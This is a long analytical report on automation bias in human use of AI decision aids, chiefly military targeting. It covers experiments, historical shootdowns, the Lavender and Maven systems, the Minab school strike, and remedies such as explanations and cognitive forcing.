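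This result shows that military personnel can be more cautious with a system than with a colleague, whereas legal scholars often assume that officers will approve whatever the software recommends. It doesn't show whether the personnel were too cautious or not cautious enough. If the human officers' information was more reliable than the system's, it was sensible to approve their recommendations more often. Someone slightly less willing to approve the system's recommendations might still have approved a wrong one. More detail closed the gap, which suggests that people disliked acting on a recommendation they couldn't examine. That objection seems reasonable when civilians may die. But if an explanation makes people more willing to approve strikes in general, it could also lead them to accept more wrong recommendations.

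Software may sometimes make no difference. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*) showed people simulated battlefield scenes and asked whether they would shoot. In some scenes, software labelled objects as people, vehicles or buildings. The labels had no significant effect in simple scenes, where people felt confident in what they could see. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt some of the fears and some of the hopes about such software. The result also fits the other experiments, in which advice had most influence on people who were unsure, and those are unfortunately also the cases in which an army would most want the software's help.

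### What officers say about trust

Senior officers say they are wary of AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train people for the highest ranks. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate a series of descriptions while the researcher randomly varies several features at once to estimate how much each one affects the rating. Each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. Lushenko converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

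Civilian deaths affected trust the most, lowering it by 0.31 when the number went from the smallest to the largest. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with control shared between human and machine. The highest precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Trust did not depend on which other countries had the technology. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

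Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. The results show that officers have demanding standards, but not that they act on them. At West Point, people's attitudes to AI did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice. The scenarios also told officers how many civilians had died, which a commander doesn't know when a recommendation arrives. An officer who distrusts any system that kills hundreds of civilians may still approve a strike because the screen shows an empty building.

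### From a short task to a targeting cell

The experiments are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting error rates in war. If people rely on advice when they are unsure, and skilled people reject more of the wrong advice, the same is probably true of military analysts. But wrong recommendations misled cadets 8% of the time, and there is no reason to expect the same rate among analysts.

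The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and they earned a tiny amount of course credit for finishing it, whether or not their answers were right. Each cadet received about nine pieces of advice, half of them wrong. A tool that an army uses every day would presumably be right much more often, and its users would have weeks or months to grow complacent, which 12 minutes doesn't allow. Real analysts might therefore miss a larger share of the errors than the cadets did, although they would also have more experience and much more reason to care.

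Advice is also harder to check in the field than in the easier aircraft rounds, where everything people needed was on the screen. In the harder rounds, one identifying feature was completely hidden, and participants in the nine-country survey switched about 3 percentage points more often. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of their count of errors because nobody could have verified the advice. But a grainy picture of men carrying long objects is more like these rounds than the easier ones.

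The West Point study couldn't measure errors of omission. Participants couldn't revise their answers when no advice arrived, so the study couldn't show whether they took silence to mean that all was well. The attack on the Gaza beach, which was close to an error of omission, suggests that this gap matters.

Participants in the aircraft task also worked alone, whereas military staff work on targeting in teams. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that a US Army corps using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. More people might catch more mistakes, but each might also assume that someone else had checked. In the flight simulator, two-person crews did no better than people working alone. Kahn and colleagues point out that if staff trust the software too much because their orders or procedures call for it, the resulting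 errors come from the institution rather than from any individual's bias.

An experiment that measures how people respond to each recommendation can't show the effect of receiving many more of them. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. Suppose that officers approve 60% of the analysts' targets but only 40% of the system's. In an experiment, this would count as algorithm aversion, yet the officers would go from approving 60 strikes a year to approving 20 a day.

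## What has happened when targeting systems advised people in war?

In wars, people use targeting software alongside ageing databases, tight deadlines and orders about how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Any of these can cause a strike on the wrong people, so automation bias is only one possible explanation. To find the cause, investigators need a record of what the software showed, what the person did with it and what the rules allowed. They had most of this after a shootdown in 1988. For Gaza and Iran, the public has mainly statements from officials, most of them anonymous.

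### The chain from detection to strike

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes targeting as a cycle in which armed forces designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets. Decision support systems can help at every step. Older systems use fixed formulas, for example to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. The table shows a simplified chain.

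| Step | What software can do | What a person could still notice |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Mark a vehicle in a video, or score a phone user | The mark is on the wrong object or person |
| Nomination | Turn detections or database entries into a ranked list with coordinates | The entry is years old |
| Checking | Compare the site with new images and lists of protected places | A playground, or a new wall |
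| Legal review | Estimate how many civilians a strike would harm | The estimate rests on no recent observation |
| Approval | Summarise the case on one screen | There is no need to strike today |
| Strike | Match a weapon to the target | Someone has just walked into view |

According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), US forces follow roughly this order, and a three-star commander usually approves the target. British doctrine adds a policy adviser. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the legal adviser says whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and the policy adviser says whether they should. But if the file describes a school as a naval base, both advisers may reason well and still give the wrong advice.

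Having several reviewers protects civilians only if they look at different evidence. Suppose three people check a target, and each has an 80% chance of catching a mistake. If they check independently, fewer than 1% of mistakes get past all three. But if they all rely on the same wrong database entry, every mistake in it gets through, no matter how many people sign off.

One way to separate a person's bias from an institution's choice is to imagine a careful officer with the same orders, time and information. If that officer would have stopped the strike, the person who approved it is at least partly at fault. Otherwise, the cause is the data, the deadline or the rules. Personal bias and institutional choice can overlap, because an armed force can train its staff to trust a machine too much.

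### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Air-defence crews faced this problem long before militaries used machine learning. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The jet's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. Ten days later another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

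The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the first shootdown found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. If they had waited a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But waiting would have risked their lives if the threat had been real, because an anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their radar.

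This looks like automation bias that the crew had learned in training. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft. Because Iraq fired very few missiles, even a tiny error rate could produce more false alarms than real ones. A careful officer with the same training and the same minute to decide might well have fired too.

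On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them and sending a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the captain had only minutes to decide whether to fire.

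The US Navy's inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that people under stress had unconsciously distorted its data to fit the attack they expected. Nobody seems to have judged the readings unreliable, so this was a misreading rather than algorithm aversion. The display made the misreading easier because it showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare one reading with the next. Later analysts have suggested that the system gave the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a plane that was descending. If someone looked up the old number, they would have read out the other plane's altitude.

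An order to trust the machine more would have helped on the Vincennes but done harm in the Patriot battery. Investigators could distinguish the two failures largely because they had data. Aegis recorded its readings on tape, so the navy could compare them with what the crew said the system had shown.

### Gaza: a rubber stamp or a commander's decision?

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described two targeting systems in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Gospel recommended buildings to bomb in Gaza, while Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At its peak, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. *Human oversight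 won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the reporting as showing that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that Lavender was wrong up to 10% of the time.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and describes its systems as tools that help analysts cross-check intelligence. It says analysts must examine each target independently and that only a commander can decide to attack. Defenders of the process add that legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise the suggested targets together in a target room.

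People also cite the Washington Post against the claim that checks took seconds. In *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war* (2024), Elizabeth Dwoskin described a longer procedure, in which an analyst vetted a recommendation before a senior officer added it to the list of targets. But Dwoskin also reported that, at the start of the war, the military cut the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one.

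These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a commander can make the final decision on every target and still spend only 20 seconds on each. Reviews may also have been slow when the target was a building or a senior commander, and quick when it was a suspected junior fighter.

If the 20-second checks were common, they could have caught few of Lavender's mistakes. At an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 wrongly marked people. Most of them were presumably men, so confirming the target's sex would not have cleared them.

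Even so, this is weak evidence of automation bias. Abraham writes that the military checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time and then authorised officers to use it widely. An officer who then approved its recommendations was not necessarily overestimating its accuracy, because the military had measured the error rate and accepted it. Abraham's sources also said that the rules allowed a strike to kill 15 or 20 civilians if the target was a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 if the target was a senior commander. The Israeli military disputes this too. If the sources are right, an unbiased officer who followed these rules would still have approved strikes that killed many civilians.

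People also chose the score at which Lavender flagged someone. Suppose one cut-off flags 10,000 people, 5% of them wrongly, and a lower cut-off adds another 10,000, 20% of them wrongly. The number of people wrongly flagged rises from 500 to 2,500, even though officers check each name as carefully as before.

Longer checks were possible despite the pressure of war. At an hour per name, 100 officers working eight hours a day could have checked all 37,000 names in about 46 days, and the war lasted far longer than that. The military may have had reasons for going faster, since a delay would have let some real fighters escape or attack, but those reasons concern policy rather than the psychology of the officers checking the names.

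Logs could settle much of the argument if they recorded each recommendation, what evidence the officer opened, how long the review took and whether the officer rejected the recommendation. If a tool is wrong in one case out of ten, careful reviewers should reject about a tenth of its recommendations, mostly the wrong ones. If officers rejected almost none, "rubber stamp" is a fair description. Their written orders would then show whether they had the time and authority to check recommendations and reject them.

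### What Maven is for

The main American system began as Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to find objects in drone video. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that Google worked on it until 2018, when staff protests led it to withdraw, and that the software company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text reports on one screen. It can suggest targets, supply their coordinates and rank them by importance.

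Supporters value AI targeting tools above all for their speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), said during the Iran war that AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or even days, and that humans would always make the final decision. Two people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that its pace had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. Nadibaidze and colleagues also list possible humanitarian advantages. For example, software that spots a family near a target could save their lives, and staff who prepare a target list faster could use the time saved to check it.

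That second benefit depends on commanders using the saved time in this way. They can also use it to strike more targets or to cut staff, as when a US Army corps used 20 people for work that had once taken 2,000. A guided missile is more likely to hit the building someone chose, but this precision protects the neighbours only if the choice was right.

Shabibi describes an early strike in which Maven correctly detected a vehicle but the people killed were apparently harmless. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, and Maven picked out a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, who lost an arm, the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home. The other two died. The US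 military rejected his claim.

Maven only detected the vehicle, and a person judged it to be a threat. Without the detection, though, the men would probably have driven home, because nobody would have had to decide whether the vehicle was a threat. A system that detects more gives commanders more chances to stop a real attack, but also to misjudge a harmless car.

In a wider analysis covering Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017, Shabibi found no evidence that the software reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased, according to the investigation's headline. But which strikes used Maven is still classified, and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, which could by itself explain a rise in deaths.

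### How a school stayed on a target list

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Staff had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to ask them to fetch their children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

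Counts of the dead differ. The monitoring group Airwars identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total at between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157. Iranian state media have reported 168 children and 14 adults, but *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives 168 as a minimum for everyone killed. U.S. senators cited at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children, in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). Airwars found 34 adults among the people it named, so the figure of 168 children may well have originally included adults.

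The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2017, a play area was visible on Google Earth.

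The US military's target database, kept by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), did not reflect these changes. Each site in the database has a number and an office responsible for updating its entry. Specialists may designate a building years before a war. The entry may then go without another review until commanders consider a strike, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The New York Times (2026) adds that the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles rather than its navy.

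One analyst identified the school as early as 2019, but a US official told Associated Press that the finding was not shared widely enough between agencies, and the staff who developed targets did not know about it. A separate surveillance tool also detected the changes at the site, but these never reached the database either.

The Pentagon keeps lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places, but Wes Bryant, who worked in its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said they were well known to be out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the centre's staff, which stopped its work on updating the lists. ProPublica reports that Bryant lost his job in the cuts. Part of the staff shortage predated the cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for it in 2017, according to The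 Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

### What Maven added at Minab

Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), is the most detailed account of Maven's role in the strike. It relied on people involved in the military's internal review. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended the site for attack on the first day, when US forces struck 1,000 targets. Some Centcom staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Preparing a list of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts, and no civilian-harm specialists assessed the site.

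The remark about too much confidence is the most direct evidence of automation bias in any of the recent cases. It comes from people who took part in the review and had presumably heard from the staff concerned. But they made it after the disaster, when any confidence in the list would look excessive, and they didn't specify what the staff could have checked.

Others blame people and their data. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) takes this view, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since the US had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Maven runs partly on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New York Times reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but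 does not directly create targets. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

Palantir could be right in a narrow sense. If Maven passed on a wrong label from the database, it worked as its designers intended, and a planner using a printed list would have received the same label. But that planner would have needed longer to prepare 1,000 targets, and somebody might have looked at a recent image in that time. How clearly a screen shows the age of its data also affects whether anyone questions the data.

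Sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained warnings that the intelligence on sites in Iran was badly out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school.

If this is accurate, commanders in the Minab strike accepted the software's recommendation and rejected its warning, choosing the faster option both times. This does not fit the usual picture of automation bias, in which people trust all of a computer's output. A careful officer who saw such a warning would have asked for a new image. Going ahead without one looks like a choice about risk by commanders who had reason to know that the data might be wrong. It is unclear whether planners who worked only in Maven also saw the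 warnings. If they did not, their superiors' choice also deprived them of the best reason to check.

Haste was part of that choice. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide because they thought a missile was coming at them. A school building does not move, and the US and Israel decided when the war would begin, after spending what the Israeli military called "thousands of hours" identifying sites. If checking recent images takes half an hour per site, ten analysts could have rechecked the first day's 1,000 targets in a little over six working days. The full list had several thousand targets, and planners added hundreds of sites in the last weeks, so a complete recheck would have needed more analysts or a later start to the war.

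Many people can die even when the error rate is low. If the school had been the only wrong target on the first day, the list would have been 99.9% accurate, and more than 150 people would still have died. A military that strikes 1,000 sites in a day instead of 50 needs an error rate 20 times lower to make the same number of mistakes.

### The inquiry and the new checks

A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found in March that the US was at fault, according to US press reports. The officer in charge submitted a fuller report in April, and Centcom has held it since. Cohen reports that only a handful of officers could see what service members had said in interviews. Commanders also did not order the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. One official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace this stage, while another source said the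 two could have run at the same time.

President Trump has said of the strike, "I don't think it was us". According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) noted on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them.

The strike could have come from bad data, haste, policy or automation bias, and the public evidence supports the first three better than the fourth. Unpublished records could change that. System logs would show when someone last updated the entry, who saw the warning about its age, who dismissed it, and whether reviewers opened a recent image before they approved the site. To find out whether staff trusted Maven in particular, investigators could compare how often staff rejected its recommendations with how often they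 rejected targets that analysts had nominated by hand, at the same pace and with data of the same age. Written orders about tempo and staffing would show how much choice the reviewers had.

The military changed its procedures before it published any findings. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Centcom has tightened its targeting rules and uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. According to Keating, Palantir has upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This could well have caught the mistake at Minab if the new review draws on fresh images, or on findings like those of the surveillance tool that detected the changes. Checking the same old entry again would have repeated the error. An extra warning would also achieve little if commanders could bypass it as they bypassed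 the earlier ones.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with the help of AI. Forces prepared to board the ship, and military planes were already in the air when officials discovered the error, shortly before the operation. One source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war". Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

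Lillis and Cohen's account rests on anonymous sources, four of them according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the analyst had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo. *Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026), a retelling of the CNN story in Brittiney V's personal newsletter, says the analyst then used AI a second time to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report. If so, the format would have suggested a degree of vetting that had not taken place, much as a well-formed citation suggests that a law clerk has looked up the case.

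Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but notes that CNN did not explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how anyone found the mistake. The label plausibly fits the analyst, who may have trusted a chatbot's claim about nuclear components too much to check the cargo records. But the analyst may instead have checked the records and misread them, or had no time to check them before a deadline. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

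If the report did not mention AI, the officers who planned the boarding were trusting a colleague's work, as officers do every day, and could not have been biased towards a machine they didn't know about. A saved copy of the conversation would show what the analyst asked and what the chatbot's answers were. The analyst's search history would show what the analyst checked afterwards, and the report would show whether its readers knew that the analyst had used a chatbot to help write it.

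## What helps people catch the machine's errors?

A good remedy makes people accept less wrong advice without making them reject much more of the right advice. If a border agency told its officers to ignore all of the tool's flags, they would never accept a wrong one, but they would also miss every correct one.

As before, let a be the tool's accuracy, c the share of its wrong advice that people correct, and r the share of its right advice after which they end up right. If a remedy raises c by Δc and lowers r by Δr, people are right more often overall only when

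(1 − a) × Δc > a × Δr

If the tool is right 90% of the time, a remedy that lowers people's accuracy by one percentage point when the tool is right has to raise it by more than nine points when the tool is wrong to improve accuracy overall. A smaller gain can still be worthwhile if following wrong advice would kill a family and rejecting right advice would only delay a strike.

### Explanations

Many researchers hoped that people would spot bad advice from software if it came with an explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identifies a flaw in the evidence for this. In earlier experiments the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so an explanation could raise their accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the AI more often.

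Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Also highlighting the words behind the AI's answer did not raise accuracy further (88%).

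This average combines two opposite effects. The explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but in two of the three tasks they made people less accurate when it was wrong. The exception was the book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there. Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In a sample of participants' own accounts, 5% of those who had seen explanations said they did this, while 9% said they used them to skim the text faster.

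Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that knowing how the software produced the answer isn't enough. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people that support this view. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

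This fits the earlier rule that checking is worthwhile when p × d × L > k. A good explanation lowers k, the effort of checking, or raises d, the chance that checking exposes a mistake. The assistant tested in Los Angeles did both by linking each claim to a passage in the file. An explanation of a risk score helps less. If it shows that a defendant got 3 points for a pending charge, the judge can find out whether the charge is still pending, but not whether the defendant will be arrested again. Fok argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

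### The parole experiment

An explanation could also warn people that a tool is biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 non-expert Americans, half of them Black and half white, to decide whether to grant parole. The researchers adapted the candidates' profiles from COMPAS records so that neither race nor sex was related to criminal history or reoffending.

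Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The order varied. The recommendations were right exactly half the time and the charts were random, so neither could help anyone predict reoffending.

| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
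| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | none given | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Average accuracy gap between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap to expect from chance alone | about 28 points | about 20 points | about 14 points |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. The gap did shrink, but the number of decisions also rose from 8 to 32. Someone with no racial bias who judges four Black and four white candidates will often get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. With 16 candidates in each group, such accidents mostly even out. The expected gap from chance is roughly

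0.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the person's accuracy and n the number of candidates in each group. This gives the fifth row of the table, which closely tracks the gaps in the fourth. The researchers report that a simulation they ran beforehand showed no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but this arithmetic suggests a large one.

They also report that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% to 53% and then 63%. But half the candidates reoffended and participants were about 60% accurate throughout, so more than half of all refusals in each condition must have been correct. The 45% probably comes from averaging the percentages of individual participants who refused parole only a few times in eight cases.

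The paper doesn't report agreement with right and wrong advice separately, but both rates can be calculated from its averages. Without the chart, people accepted about 68% of the right recommendations and 49% of the wrong ones. With it, they accepted about 66% and 47%, and the overall drop in agreement was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the charts helped people tell right advice from wrong, and they clearly made the system harder to use.

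### Making people stop and think

Another approach is to interrupt people before they can accept the advice. Psychologists call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from fields such as aviation and medicine. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

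The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click a button to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. Results were not significantly different across these three kinds of interruption, so the table combines them. It leaves out the choice of replacement.

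| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | none given | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right when the AI was right (calculated from the averages) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The interruptions raised accuracy by 19 points when the advice was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those questions. They also seem to have lowered accuracy by about five points when the advice was right, which was three-quarters of the time, so overall accuracy hardly changed. If both effects were the same for other tools, interruptions would raise overall accuracy only for tools that are right less than about 79% of the time. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, they would lower it by two to three points. The five-point loss is rough because it comes from rounded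 averages, and it could partly be chance.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes the most effective interruptions as often frustrating or cumbersome for users. In the meal experiment, interruptions made users' ratings of the system only modestly worse. On a five-point scale, people rated its complexity at 2.95 with interruptions and 2.64 without. Their wish to use it frequently fell from 3.78 to 3.62, which was not statistically significant. People who liked or trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong, which is a greater concern for any agency that chooses software by popularity.

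A 30-second wait would take up an eighth of the four minutes that Los Angeles court staff have for each default judgment. Over 30,000 requests a year, it would add 250 hours, which a large court could manage. The wait would help only if staff used it to look at the file.

Deciding before seeing the tool's advice loses most of the time the tool would save, because people must first do the whole task themselves. It may also protect them less than it seems to. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants gave verdicts in mock legal cases before or after seeing an AI's assessment. When the AI was wrong, verdicts given beforehand were closer to what the testimony indicated. Those participants hadn't yet seen the AI's advice, so the comparison doesn't show what happens once people see it. In the aircraft and drone experiments, people always answered first, and many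 still switched to the machine's wrong answer. A first judgement is a better safeguard if the institution records it and has someone else review the case whenever the final decision differs.

Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that have improved people's reliance on AI. The results may not carry over to risk assessment. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, a task far closer to a parole or bail decision than choosing ingredients is. Three kinds of interruption all failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, and they worked especially poorly for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

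People may catch more errors if they are interrupted only when they are likely to over-trust the tool. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forcing users to pause when their trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not make them accept more good advice.

### Questions and counter-evidence

A pause gives people time to think but doesn't show them what to check. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding software that questions a doctor about a planned decision instead of recommending one. It could point to a test result that fits the diagnosis poorly, or ask what else would explain the symptoms. A useful question for analysts following a white Corolla would have been how often an ordinary driver does the same things.

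Jovchevski and colleagues think there is less risk of people deferring to the questioning software, because it gives no answers to defer to. This is partly convincing, but questions can also influence a decision. If the questions cover only missed court dates and never the defendant's job, a judge will probably become stricter. Jovchevski and colleagues also concede that people may come to answer the questions as a formality. They suggest preventing this with unpredictable follow-up questions, which would take even more time.

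Another possible aid is a "defeater", a warning that gives a specific reason to doubt a recommendation. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to distrust the data behind it, such as that nobody has reviewed a target's database entry for years. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, such as a recent image showing a playground. Defeaters should be more useful than general questions because they show contrary evidence to someone who might not have looked for it.

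Too many warnings would make the important ones easy to miss. Suppose a tool is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and a defeater (a reason to doubt the recommendation) appears for nine of its ten errors and for 10% of its correct recommendations. Staff would see 108 warnings, only nine of them justified. They could easily learn to ignore them all, and Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how much warning is too much.

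These ideas are mostly still proposals. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) developed a set of questions for clinical decisions in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* and discussed it with two medical and three educational researchers. Such discussions can show whether the questions seem sensible, but not whether they prevent errors.

Simpler forms of counter-evidence have had mixed results. Bansal and colleagues showed people the case for the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed less with the low-confidence advice, but their final accuracy did not improve, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding the right one. *Adjust for Trust* reports better results from showing arguments against the AI's advice when users' trust was high and arguments for it when trust was low.

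### Showing confidence and the age of the data

In the beer-review experiment, the AI made seven of its eight errors on the 25 reviews, out of 50, where it was least confident. Someone with time to read only half the reviews carefully could have chosen those 25. An agency could direct scarce staff the same way if its tool's confidence is well calibrated, as Bansal and colleagues made sure theirs was.

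Jovchevski and colleagues report that automation bias tends to be stronger when the software doesn't display a confidence level for each case, and when it recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the user's analysis. This is a reason to show a commander the evidence about a vehicle without recommending a strike. But displaying confidence doesn't reliably help, and it made no significant difference in the meal experiment.

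Confidence figures also don't reflect some errors. Software can correctly match a building to its database entry with 99% confidence even when the entry is ten years out of date. Separately showing when someone last checked the entry would address that problem, and the date takes a second to read. The evidence for this is indirect, and a warning alone may not be enough, since commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the strike on the school in Minab. A stronger design would remove a site from the approval list until someone had looked at a recent image.

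### What an institution can change

Accountability can reduce errors, depending on what people are accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues summarise a flight-simulator study by Linda Skitka and her colleagues, in which people made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy, but not when they were accountable for the joystick task. Other psychologists doubt that accountability reduces bias in general.

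Judges already face more public pressure over releases than over detentions, and adding to that pressure would probably make them detain more people. A fairer review would cover a random sample of both releases and detentions and assess how well the judge had weighed the evidence.

Institutions often make it harder to disagree with a tool than to agree with it. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that if staff must write a long justification for departing from a recommendation, they will gradually stop doing so. In the emissions experiment, people likewise rejected fewer figures when they had to type in a correction. A record of dissent is still valuable, because later reviewers can see what somebody noticed. Requiring a short reason for every decision, whether or not it follows the tool, would produce that record without creating extra work only for those who disagree.

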